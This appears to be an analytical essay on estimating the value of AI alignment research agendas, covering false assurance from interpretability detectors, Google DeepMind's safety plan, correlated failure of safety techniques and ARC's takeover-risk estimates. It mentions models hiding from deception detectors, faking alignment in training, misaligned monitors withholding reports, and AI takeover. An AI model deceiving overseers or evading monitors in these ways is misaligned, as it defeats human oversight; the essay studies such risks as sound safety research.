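Anthropic's original tests of Sonnet 4.5 show how a test can work as designed and still give false assurance. The model scored 0%, and a developer who had those tests but no way to detect evaluation awareness could easily have concluded that it had no alignment problems.

The damage depends on what people would have done otherwise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive, and will release it only if the chance falls below 5%. A detector never raises a false alarm and is supposed to catch 90% of deceptive models. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the chance that the model is deceptive appears to be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%, and the developer releases it.

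Suppose that deceptive models have become good at hiding from the detector, so it catches only 10% of them. The chance that a model is deceptive after a silent result is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%, barely below the 20% before the test. Yet the silent result has led the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the detector still helps, because it catches one deceptive model in ten. An assessor therefore has to ask what the user will do after a reassuring result.

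Interpretability tools can fail in this way for several reasons. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. One of Gao's commenters worries that using the readings to correct a model gives it an incentive to hide whatever the tool looks for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises tools that translate activations into words, because the translator can invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

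Even the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 may be misleading, because the steering vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour and caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team doesn't think this happened but says researchers must check for it.

The other kind of harm is faster progress in capabilities. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in the text) led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual language model design. The essay counts this in favour of interpretability, but from the standpoint of Takeover Avoidance it is a harm that the safety benefits would have to outweigh.

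Researchers disagree about whether interpretability does more good than harm. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* predicts that it will be net dangerous by default. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo says it is one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. An assessor can't settle this for the whole field, but can ask who would use a particular result first and whether capabilities researchers were about to find it anyway.

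### Does partial success in alignment count at all?

The third test assumes that reducing risk a little is worth something. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that people must align a superhuman AI system on the first critical try. People can repair the damage and learn from it when a weak system misbehaves, but they get no second attempt if the system can overpower humanity. On this view, methods tested on weak systems will face their decisive test only when failure is fatal, so a near miss ends the same way as a complete failure.

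Their view depends on the assumption that the threshold for safety is high, that the first system capable of taking over must meet it, and that present methods are far from doing so. Under this assumption, an unfinished agenda can still help if it changes how the first attempt to build such a system goes or persuades people not to try.

Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get the critical try right, but he thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures before it. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin. He sees some risk that methods that work now will fail once AI systems are able to take over. But he thinks researchers can already use trial and error on the underlying problems, such as supervising systems that are more capable than people.

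Shah defended partial progress in an argument with Ngo in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. Ngo had complained that much of the field no longer even tries to solve alignment. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental improvements. He added that measures such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody can know beforehand that they will be enough. Ngo said he wants more science, by which he means work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He thinks engineering might also reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it can easily do harm. Shah agreed that engineering could backfire, but he still expects it to reduce the risk substantially on the whole.

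Shah's argument relies on what he calls a logistic success curve, where each equal step of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The table shows the effect when each step doubles the odds.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
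| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The same piece of research is worth about 17 times as much to someone who starts at 50% as to someone who starts at 1%. This is why Shah was surprised that Ngo thinks catastrophe is less likely than not but still distrusts incremental work. Shah names some ways to hold both views, such as believing people can't tell which changes are improvements, but finds them unlikely.

Even if safety depends on passing a sharp threshold, partial progress can still help when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the world's preparation is scored from 0 to 100, with disaster below the threshold and safety above it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, raising the score from 40 to 50 raises the chance of safety from 40% to 50%. If the threshold is certainly above 90, the same improvement adds nothing by itself. Dismissing partial success therefore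 requires confidence that the threshold is far above the current level of preparation, as well as a belief that near misses are fatal.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI strategy, doesn't have that confidence. He thinks that aligning the first roughly human-level systems could be anything from trivial to extremely hard, and that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further progress. He therefore prefers a "playbook" to a plan. For him, a plan assumes failure unless several goals are met, whereas each play in a playbook can help on its own. He most favours measures that help a little if they partly succeed, help a lot if they largely succeed, and still help if the others are neglected.

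In one of Karnofsky's examples, interpretability researchers might catch a model that seems to have become well behaved in training but is checking each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. A single convincing observation like this could strengthen the case for safety standards, even if nobody could explain the rest of the model. Karnofsky also hopes that safe systems of roughly human ability could help with research on their successors, which would let developers approach the threshold in stages. He acknowledges that people who think the odds of success are very low by default will want something more like a plan.

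John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, instead values partial progress on the foundations of agency and alignment because he thinks it would give researchers better questions and measurements. In *The Plan* (2021), he argues that researchers are too confused about both to recognise whether a practical improvement brings them closer to the goal. He compares such improvements to increasing the range of a glider in the hope of reaching the Moon. If he learned that time was running out, he would spend the last 18 to 24 months building something from the best understanding available.

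Wentworth's own research on abstraction was meant to work this way. It is about how to identify the high-level concepts, such as "tree", that summarise a detailed system. He needed this for his theory of agents, but he also expected it to produce strong interpretability tools much sooner. If he had learned that advanced AI was two years away, he would have spent a few months making his algorithms efficient and then applied them to interpretability. He assumes that trial and error cannot reach the threshold today, but that it can with better theory, perhaps before the theory is complete.

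A sub-result can be useful even when it is wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) writes that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but still thinks the field is making progress. Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less accurately than the one it replaced, and computer science grew out of an inconclusive debate about the foundations of mathematics. Shimi sees the same pattern in ARC's early work on getting AI systems to report what they know. He disagreed with its framing and with each proposed solution, but the work pushed other researchers to either solve the problem or explain precisely why they couldn't.

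Shimi can accept a very high threshold because he doesn't expect any of today's proposals to clear it. He has to assume that enough time remains for others to find the useful part of a mistake and build on it. When he wrote, he thought the field might have 5 to 15 years, which he called a tight deadline. An assessor who credits a sub-result from an agenda with advancing knowledge should therefore estimate how long the follow-up work would take and compare that with how much time its proponents think is left.

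## Calculating the chance and value of full and partial success

An assessor who knows which sub-results a goal needs, and what each is worth alone, can estimate an agenda's expected value from the chance that everything works, the chance of each mixed outcome, and the value of each outcome. Most of these inputs are guesses, so the estimate will be rough, but calculating it shows which guesses matter. Some common mistakes can make the estimate several times too high or too low.

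### The chance that everything works

The 13% for A, B, C and D holds only if the parts are independent. In general, the assessor has to multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, where P(B | A) is the chance that B succeeds given that A has:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

Suppose A has a 60% chance of success, and its success would be a good sign for B, raising B's chance from 60% to 75%. Success with both would raise C's chance to 84%, and success with all three would raise D's to 88%. The chance that all four succeed is then about 33%, more than twice the original 13%, even though each part on its own still has a 60% chance.

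To judge the last factor, the assessor has to imagine that A, B and C have already worked and ask what people would know by then. Three successes might mean that the team is unusually good or that the problem is easier than it looked. An assessor who uses today's estimate of D ignores this evidence. The chain gives the same answer whichever order the components are taken in, so it is usually most convenient to follow the order in which the results would arrive.

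If a proposal gives only each part's chance of success, we can still set limits on the chance that all the parts succeed. The full goal can't be likelier than its least likely part, and its chance of failure is at most the sum of the parts' chances of failure. Eight parts at 90% each therefore have a joint chance between 20% and 90%, and it is 43% if they are independent. For four parts at 60% each, the range is 0% to 60%.

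### Eight conditions for Google DeepMind's plan

A recent dispute over a real plan shows how much an estimate depends on the way the assessor sets up the chain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of the paper's main concerns is misalignment, which it defines as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.

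In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (June 2026), Michael Dickens called this the best plan he knew of from any leading AI company. But he objected that the whole plan fails if any one of a series of conditions is false. He listed eight and said there are many more.

| Dickens's condition | Its role in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| 1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps | An explicit assumption |
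| 2. Once stronger capabilities appear, people have enough time to work out safeguards | Needed, though AI systems could do some of the work |
| 3. Google or someone else can tell which level of capability is dangerous | Needed where safeguards start only at a set level |
| 4. Tests reveal a model's dangerous capabilities | Needed for the same reason |
| 5. The AI systems that help with alignment are aligned, or their misalignment is easy to spot, or they don't need to be aligned | Three alternative routes |
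| 6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research, instead of something more profitable | Needed if AI systems must do much of the research |
| 7. An AI system good enough to solve alignment isn't an existential threat | Needed in the same case |
| 8. An AI system short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Needed in the same case |

Dickens rightly argues that conditions which are each probably true can be much less likely to be true together. He doesn't calculate a figure, but if each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. The 17% assumes that the plan needs every condition and that the conditions are unrelated, and neither assumption fits this plan well.

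The first four conditions are connected, because predictable improvement in capabilities makes it easier to prepare safeguards, decide which level of capability is dangerous and design tests for it. The connection is imperfect, though. Shah and colleagues assume only that capabilities won't jump when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. They think AI could speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to react, even without a jump.

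The last three conditions concern AI systems that do alignment research. Google DeepMind's plan doesn't aim primarily at building such systems, but its researchers may hand more safety work to AI if progress accelerates. Condition 2 and the last three are therefore closer to alternative routes than to joint requirements, since either people have enough time or AI systems do much of the work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people have enough time and, if they don't, a 50% chance that AI research fills the gap. The plan then has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, chance of getting past this point. Multiplying the two probabilities, as if both routes were required, would give 30%.

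Condition 8 also belongs to a larger goal than the plan's. Dickens wants a path to aligned superintelligence, whereas Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for future work. He can reasonably argue that they should aim higher, but that is a different objection from saying the plan will fail to meet its own goal.

Dickens drafted his essay soon after the plan came out, finished it a year later, and says he isn't sure what the companies' current plans are. The plan he criticizes is still current. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall vision. The team has since published a roadmap for AI control, which means limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do. It has also started work on aligning today's Gemini models, partly because near-future versions may drive AI research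 directly. If they do, Google DeepMind will depend more on conditions 5 to 8 than the 2025 paper suggests.

### Two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's plan also has an alternative route. The first line of defence is to train an aligned model. The second, in case training fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and close monitoring. Dickens quotes this passage as an example of the breadth he would like to see more of.

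The value of the second line of defense depends on how well it works when the first has failed. Suppose that the conditions both lines need, such as enough time, hold 70% of the time, and that when they hold, training produces an aligned model 60% of the time. With training alone, the plan succeeds 42% of the time. If monitoring and access limits have a 60% chance of working when training fails under those conditions, the total rises to 59%. If they have only a 30% chance, it rises to 50%. The total can't exceed 70%, because neither line helps when the shared conditions fail.

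There are reasons to expect the lower figure. In the 2025 plan, monitors that use little compute pass the most suspicious cases to more capable ones, which may rely on the same AI-assisted methods of judging outputs that guide the training. If they do, a failure of those methods would weaken both lines. Shah and colleagues also warn that an AI monitor may be misaligned and choose not to report what another system does. Restricting what the model can access doesn't require a trustworthy AI monitor, so this part of the second line should be less affected.

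*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* illustrates how much shared failures matter with an example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one that works is enough to keep people safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the risk of relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

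Real cases fall somewhere in between, but even an unlikely common cause of failure can account for most of the risk. If there is a 1% chance of a situation that defeats all ten techniques, the overall risk is at least 1%, and an eleventh technique with the same weakness won't reduce that 1%.

The paper compares seven techniques and finds that the three cheapest (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor) share almost all of their failure modes. All three could fail if, for example, models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. The paper calls its analysis exploratory. Because it leaves out monitoring, it can't settle how closely Google DeepMind's two lines of defence are linked. But it suggests that using several training techniques in the first line may give little more protection than using one.

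### Too many stages and too few

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of the chain the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone splits an event into many stages, guesses a probability for each, multiplies the guesses and gets a very small number. This can go wrong because the guesses aren't conditional on the earlier stages, because some of the stages are optional, or because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman reports Yudkowsky's warning that a long enough list of stages can make anything look impossible, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen it. Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's own posts, on the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), as an example of how badly this can go. Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method.

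Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can by itself make an estimate far too low. If each of the 20 steps in a routine process works 99.5% of the time, the whole process works about 90% of the time. An assessor who is uncomfortable going above 90% for any single step will calculate at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. A plan with eight real requirements is harder to complete than one with only two of them. But as Dickens notes, the number of conditions is only a rough guide. Five conditions that each hold 95% of the time, given the earlier ones, have a joint chance of 77%, while two at 50% have a joint chance of 25%.

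The opposite error is to leave stages out, especially conditions that nobody is working on. Omitting a condition has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Dickens's list, for example, leaves out whether other developers take similar precautions. Shah and colleagues write that technical work is not enough because, without those precautions, a malicious user can switch to a less secure system. Google could therefore satisfy all eight conditions and the harm its plan is meant to prevent could still occur.

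An assessor can also make a plan look too good by listing many alternative routes. One commenter on Dickens's essay suggests stacking cheap measures that are each unlikely to work but don't interfere with each other. If ten such measures each have an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40%. If the assessor is reluctant to go below 20% and gives each measure that chance, the estimate rises to 89%. And if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the true figure may be close to 5%.

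The table shows how far these choices can move the estimate for the eight conditions. All the numbers are invented.

| How the assessor treats the conditions | Chance that all of them hold |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions at 80% | 17% |
| The first at 80%, then seven at 90% given that the earlier ones hold | 38% |
| The same, without the three conditions about AI research | 52% |
| The remaining five, plus a missing condition at 70% | 37% |

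Before building the chain, the assessor can estimate the plan's overall chance directly, then compare the two results. If the direct estimate is 40% and the chain gives 5%, at least one of them is wrong. The assessor can then look for a condition in the chain that isn't needed, or for a requirement that the direct estimate left out. The assessor can also merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them as one. The total shouldn't change, because the number of stages is only a choice about how to describe the plan.

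### The spread of outcomes

We can't infer from the chance of full success what happens the rest of the time. If the parts are independent, the four-part example usually ends with some parts succeeding and others failing.

Suppose that all four parts rely on one assumption about how neural networks work, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each part has a 90% chance of success, and if it is false, each has a 30% chance. In either case, the parts succeed or fail independently. Each part still has a 60% chance of success overall, and the average number of successes is still 2.4, but the distribution of outcomes is very different.

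| Sub-results achieved | Independent parts | Parts with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| One | 15.4% | 20.8% |
| Two | 34.6% | 15.7% |
| Three | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| All four | 13.0% | 33.2% |

The chance that everything succeeds rises from 13% to 33%, and the chance that nothing succeeds rises from under 3% to 12%. The chance of a mixed outcome falls from 84.5% to 55%.

This common cause is also why the chances rise along the chain. A succeeds three times as often when the assumption is true as when it is false, so if A succeeds, the chance that the assumption is true rises from 50% to 75%. B's chance is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is 75%. Each further success makes the assumption more likely to be true, so C's chance is higher than B's, and D's is higher than C's.

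Correlation therefore helps an all-or-nothing plan, which gains nothing from scenarios where only some parts succeed. It can hurt a plan that counts on partial success as insurance. The chance of at least one success falls from 97% to 88%, and the chance of at least two from 82% to 67%. The chance of at least three rises slightly, from 48% to 52%, so the effect on a fallback target depends on how many parts it needs.

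In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes two reasons why current alignment methods could fail together. Many researchers try to adjust training so that models behave well in new situations. He considers these bets very correlated, because very capable models may learn to do whatever training is likely to reward, regardless of the details of training. If so, none of these approaches will work. Other researchers build monitors and controls to stop a takeover attempt. Christiano expects these methods to fail together once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%.

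A funder with ten projects in one of these groups may therefore be much less protected against all of them failing than if the projects were independent. To check, the funder can ask, for each pair of projects, whether learning that one had failed would lower the odds that the other would succeed. If the answer is nearly always yes, the projects probably share a common cause of failure, and the funder may be able to identify it and estimate its probability directly.

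### What each outcome is worth

To get an expected value, the assessor multiplies the probability of each outcome by what it is worth and adds the results:

Expected value = sum, over every set of sub-results, of P(exactly this set succeeds) × value of this set

Four sub-results, A, B, C and D, can succeed or fail in 16 combinations, including total failure. The outcome "exactly A and B succeed" means that C and D fail. Without "exactly", it would also include full success, and the assessor would count full success several times.

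The three plans below each have the same four parts, each part has a 60% chance of success, and full success is worth 100. In the purely conjunctive plan, anything short of full success is worth nothing. In the mixed plan, each part is worth 5 on its own, and the completion bonus is 80. In the fully modular plan, each part is worth 25 and there is no bonus.

With independent parts, the purely conjunctive plan has an expected value of 0.1296 × 100, or 13.0. For the mixed plan, one success is worth 5, two are worth 10, three are worth 15 and four are worth 100. Using the unrounded probabilities:

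0.1536 × 5 + 0.3456 × 10 + 0.3456 × 15 + 0.1296 × 100 = 22.4

When a plan's value consists only of stand-alone values and a completion bonus, its expected value is simply the sum of each part's chance of success times its own value, plus the chance of full success times the bonus. For the mixed plan, the parts contribute 4 × 0.6 × 5 = 12 and the bonus contributes 0.1296 × 80 ≈ 10.4.

| Plan | Expected value, independent parts | Expected value, with the common cause |
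|---|---|---|
| Purely conjunctive (parts worth 0, bonus 100) | 13.0 | 33.2 |
| Mixed (parts worth 5 each, bonus 80) | 22.4 | 38.6 |
| Fully modular (parts worth 25 each, no bonus) | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The common cause raises the first two figures because it makes the bonus more likely. The modular plan's expected value stays the same, since each part still succeeds 60% of the time, but its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 24 to about 36. This added risk may not matter to a funder who supports many unrelated agendas, but it should matter to one who needs this particular agenda to produce something.

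The table makes modularity look better than it is because it assigns all three plans the same value if everything works, which makes each part of the modular plan worth 25 points. In practice, a set of separately useful tools might never be as valuable together as the goal of an ambitious conjunctive plan. If full success of the conjunctive plan is worth 100, a modular plan with the same odds has the higher expected value only if its own full success is worth more than 21.6, or more than 55 with the common cause. An assessor should therefore estimate the value of full success for each plan separately before comparing their structures.

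The shortcut doesn't work when parts overlap or can do harm. Two detectors that catch the same kind of deception are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. And if A makes AI systems more capable while B is the safeguard for it, A without B may have a negative value. Suppose A without B loses 20 points. With independent parts, A succeeds and B fails 24% of the time, so the expected loss is 4.8 points, and the value of the purely conjunctive plan falls from 13.0 to 8.2. With the common cause, A succeeds without B only 15% of the time, because the two tend to succeed together. The expected loss is then 3.0 points, and the plan's value falls from 33.2 to 30.2.

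Nobody can assign these values precisely, and most assessors won't want to fill in 16 of them. They can usually start with total failure, full success and the two or three mixed outcomes that seem most likely. Assessors don't need to argue about a value if changing it within a reasonable range doesn't affect the funding decision.

### Christiano's estimate for ARC

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* gives a rare public estimate of both the chance and the value of success for a real agenda. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at 10%. He thinks that success would reduce the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot", and that ARC's doing the work now significantly raises the chance of success. Including other, smaller paths to impact, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

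The reduction is 0.4 percentage points, which is 2% of the original 20%. A reader who takes "a couple of percent" to mean percentage points would expect the risk to fall to 18% and would overestimate the effect fivefold.

An assessor can check Christiano's 10% overall estimate against his two big bets, that good explanations exist and that finding them is feasible. If the first has a 90% chance and the second has a 40% chance given the first, the chance that both hold is 36%. For the overall chance to be 10%, everything else, including meeting the deadline, would need a joint chance of about 28% if both hold. An assessor who thinks ARC is much more likely than that to finish in time should either put the overall chance above 10% or give one of the bets a lower chance.

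Getting from the 10% to the 2% takes three more numbers, and the post gives none of them. One is the fraction of takeover risk that success would remove. Another is ARC's share of the credit, meaning how much of the 10% would disappear if ARC didn't do the work now, since other people or later AI systems might get there anyway. The remaining number is the contribution of the smaller paths. In a simple model:

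Proportional fall in risk = 10% × fraction of risk removed × ARC's share + smaller paths

Setting the smaller paths aside for now, the table shows what a starting risk of 20% would fall to.

| Fraction of risk that success removes | ARC's share 20% | ARC's share 50% | ARC's share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.9% | 19.75% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| 80% | 19.7% | 19.2% | 18.7% |

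All nine cells use Christiano's 10%, but the effect in the bottom right corner is about 13 times as large as in the top left. His example of 19.6% appears in the table where success removes a quarter of the risk and ARC is responsible for most of that success. The result would be the same if success removed half the risk and ARC were responsible for 40% of that success.

The smaller paths matter most for judging how modular ARC's agenda is. If they contribute nothing, the whole 2% depends on the ambitious goals, and ARC's work is close to all-or-nothing. If they contribute 1.5% and the ambitious goals 0.5%, ARC could miss every ambitious goal and still reduce the risk from 20% to 19.7%. Christiano's total is consistent with both splits, so a funder who cares about partial success would have to ask him how it divides.

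In the model, ARC is also equally likely to succeed whether or not anyone needs its methods. Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup if more conventional methods break down, so it matters most in the 20% to 30% of cases where they do. He stresses that a takeover could also happen when conventional methods are workable, because developers might apply them badly.

We can split the 20% risk accordingly, again with invented numbers. Say existing methods break down 25% of the time and a takeover follows in half of those cases, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points. In the other 75% of cases, a takeover happens one time in ten, which accounts for the remaining 7.5. If ARC succeeds, its methods remove 80% of the risk in the breakdown cases and none in the others, and ARC's share of the credit is 50%.

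| ARC's chance when existing methods break down | ARC's chance otherwise | Overall chance | Risk after ARC's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 10% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 19.5% |
| 16% | 8% | 10% | 19.2% |

The overall chance is 10% in every row, but the benefit in the last row is four times that in the first. The first row could be right if very fast AI progress both breaks existing methods and leaves ARC too little time. The last row could be right if visible failures elsewhere bring more people and money to ARC's approach. In the comments on his post, Christiano says ARC's methods would probably work even if capable models always learn to game their training, a problem that would defeat many of the alternatives. This is a reason to think ARC won't fail merely because the others do, but it doesn't show that ARC would have enough time.

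Time may be shorter than the original estimate assumed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He forecast that fully automated AI research was several months to several years away. In November, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

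A shorter deadline lowers ARC's chance of finishing, while a higher takeover risk makes success more valuable. If the starting risk is 20%, ARC has a 10% chance of success, success removes half the risk, and ARC's share is 40%, then the risk falls by 0.4 percentage points. If the starting risk is 35%, ARC's chance is only 5%, and the other numbers stay the same, it falls by 0.35 points. ARC's work would then be worth nearly as much, even though it is half as likely to succeed.

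## Rebuilding an all-or-nothing plan so that falling short still pays

The purely conjunctive version of the four-part plan has an expected value of only 13 points out of 100. Its designers can try to make each result more likely, but they can also change how the results fit together. They can find outside users for individual results, add an alternative route, set a fallback target, write the final safety argument before doing the research, or delegate measurable parts to other people and AI systems. Two older ideas from the study of design explain when and why these changes help.

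### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down his work. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls apart, and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

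Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps in a row, which by Simon's figures happens 44 times in a million attempts. Hora needs only ten, and succeeds nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because Simon counted only about five parts of work per attempt for Hora, when most attempts run to all ten. Simon warned against taking his estimate seriously. His point was that complex things form much faster when there are stable stages along the way.

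Even without interruptions, Hora's method takes 1,110 steps per watch, 11% more than Tempus's. Tempus would be faster if the phone rang less often than about once per 5,000 parts assembled.

Research gets interrupted when a grant ends or a key researcher leaves. A half-finished proof that exists only in one person's head is then lost, like Tempus's unfinished watch, which falls apart when he puts it down. A proved lemma with its assumptions written down remains usable, like one of Hora's stable subassemblies. But Hora's customers won't pay for a tenth of a watch, so his watch is still conjunctive. Stable stages make the full goal easier to reach, but they produce partial success only if somebody has a use for the stages themselves.

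### Keeping only the parts that work

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, found a different advantage in modular design. When a computer consists of separate modules, its maker can adopt a better disk drive without accepting a worse keyboard. Each module gives designers what finance calls an option, a right to take something without an obligation to do so, because they can keep a new version if it beats the old one and discard it otherwise.

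Takizawa (2003), in *Coordination Costs and the Optimal Partition of a Product Design*, restates their model in a form that makes the gain easy to derive. Let X be how much better or worse a new design is than the old one, and suppose that X follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The designers keep the new design if X is positive and otherwise gain nothing, so on average they gain

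E[max(0, X)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now split the project into j independent parts of equal size, each of which the designers can keep or drop separately. The variances of independent parts add up to the variance of the whole, so each part has a variance of σ²/j and a standard deviation of σ/√j. Each part is then worth about 0.4σ/√j, and there are j of them:

j × 0.4σ/√j = √j × 0.4σ

Splitting the project into j parts therefore multiplies its option value by the square root of j. If σ is 100 points, the undivided project is worth 40 points, four parts are worth 80, and nine parts are worth 120. The value rises because getting the good parts no longer requires accepting the bad ones.

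Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtract the cost of creating the modular design from the total value and recommend investing only if the result is positive. Takizawa adds the cost of coordinating several teams, so fewer, larger parts are better when teams find it hard to work together. According to *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, splitting a design too finely can even stop improvement.

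Several of the model's assumptions don't hold in research, including the assumption that the parts are independent. If every pair of parts has a correlation of ρ and the uncertainty of the whole project stays the same, the multiplier is √(j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)). With four parts (j = 4), it falls from 2 to 1.26 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1 when the parts always do well or badly together.

The model also assumes that the project is as likely to be worse than the old design as better. If people expect it to be better, they will seldom want to drop any of it, so splitting it helps less. With an average value of 100 points and the same σ, the undivided project is worth 108 points and four separate parts are worth 140 in total, only 1.29 times as much.

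A more serious problem for a conjunctive agenda is that the model assumes the parts' values can be summed and a failed part can be replaced with something that already exists. A computer maker that rejects a new disk drive can keep the old one. If ARC fails to find structure in trained networks, it has no earlier method to fall back on, and the other ingredients lose most of their value. The square-root rule therefore applies to the value each part has on its own, but not to the completion bonus.

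Finally, the designers have to be able to tell good results from bad ones. One condition in Baldwin and Clark's *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* is that people can rank the outcomes afterwards. Safety research often fails this condition, since a technique that prevents deception and one that merely hides it can look the same. Suppose the designers see only a test score whose correlation with a part's true value is r, and keep the part if the score is positive. The option value is then r times what it would be with a perfect test. Splitting a project into four parts and judging them with a test for which r is 0.5 gives the same option value as an undivided project with a perfect test. If r is zero, the option is worth nothing, however many parts there are.

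### Give each result an outside user

The simplest change is to find someone outside the agenda who wants a particular result and ask them, before the work starts, what form they need it in. A developer may need code that runs on its own models, while a theorist may need a precise statement of what a proof assumes.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) sets a useful standard for writing up results. Its AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper that gave its method's training objective, data and settings and cited at least five references. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out anything a reader would need to reproduce it. A human team can adopt a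 similar rule by counting a result as finished only when an outsider has used it from the written description alone.

The extra work takes time away from the main goal. Suppose it lowers each part's chance of success from 60% to 57%, but makes each part worth 5 points on its own, while full success is still worth 100. The chance of full success falls from 13.0% to 10.6%, but the plan's expected value rises from 13.0 to 19.8. The change would remain worthwhile until each part's chance fell to about 46%.

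The 5 points count only if somebody uses the result. Downloads and citations are weak evidence of use, because people download many things they never use. Better evidence is a user who changed a decision because of the result, or who kept using it after the original team stopped helping.

### Add an alternative route at the weakest link

In the four-part plan, adding a second, independent way to supply D, also with a 60% chance of working, raises D's chance to 84%. The chance of full success rises from 13% to 0.6³ × 0.84, or 18%. It doesn't matter which part gets the backup, because all four are equally likely to fail.

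In most plans, which part a backup supports matters a great deal. If a plan needs four parts to work, and three have a 90% chance of working while the fourth has a 30% chance, the plan succeeds 22% of the time. A backup with a 60% chance of working raises this to 52% if it supports the fourth part, but only to 23% if it supports one of the others.

The gain from a backup depends on its chance of success if the main route fails, and that chance is lower when the same problem could cause both to fail.

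| Backup's chance after the main route fails | Chance of obtaining D | Chance of full success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent routes) | 84% | 18.1% |
| 37.5% | 75% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 13.8% |
| 0% | 60% | 13.0% |

The 37.5% applies if both routes depend on the common cause from the earlier example. That cause is an assumption with an even chance of being true, and each route has a 90% chance of working if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the main route fails, the assumption is probably false, so the backup is less likely to work too.

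A designer can therefore ask the main team to list everything that would defeat its approach, then look for a backup that most of those problems wouldn't defeat. The backup requires roughly one more team, even if it is never needed. Starting it only after the main approach fails would take fewer resources, but may leave too little time.

To check whether the backup route is a real alternative to the main one, the designer can ask people outside both teams how much less likely the backup would be to succeed if the main route had just failed. When the main route hits an obstacle, the designer can check whether the same obstacle stops the backup.

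### Fix a fallback target

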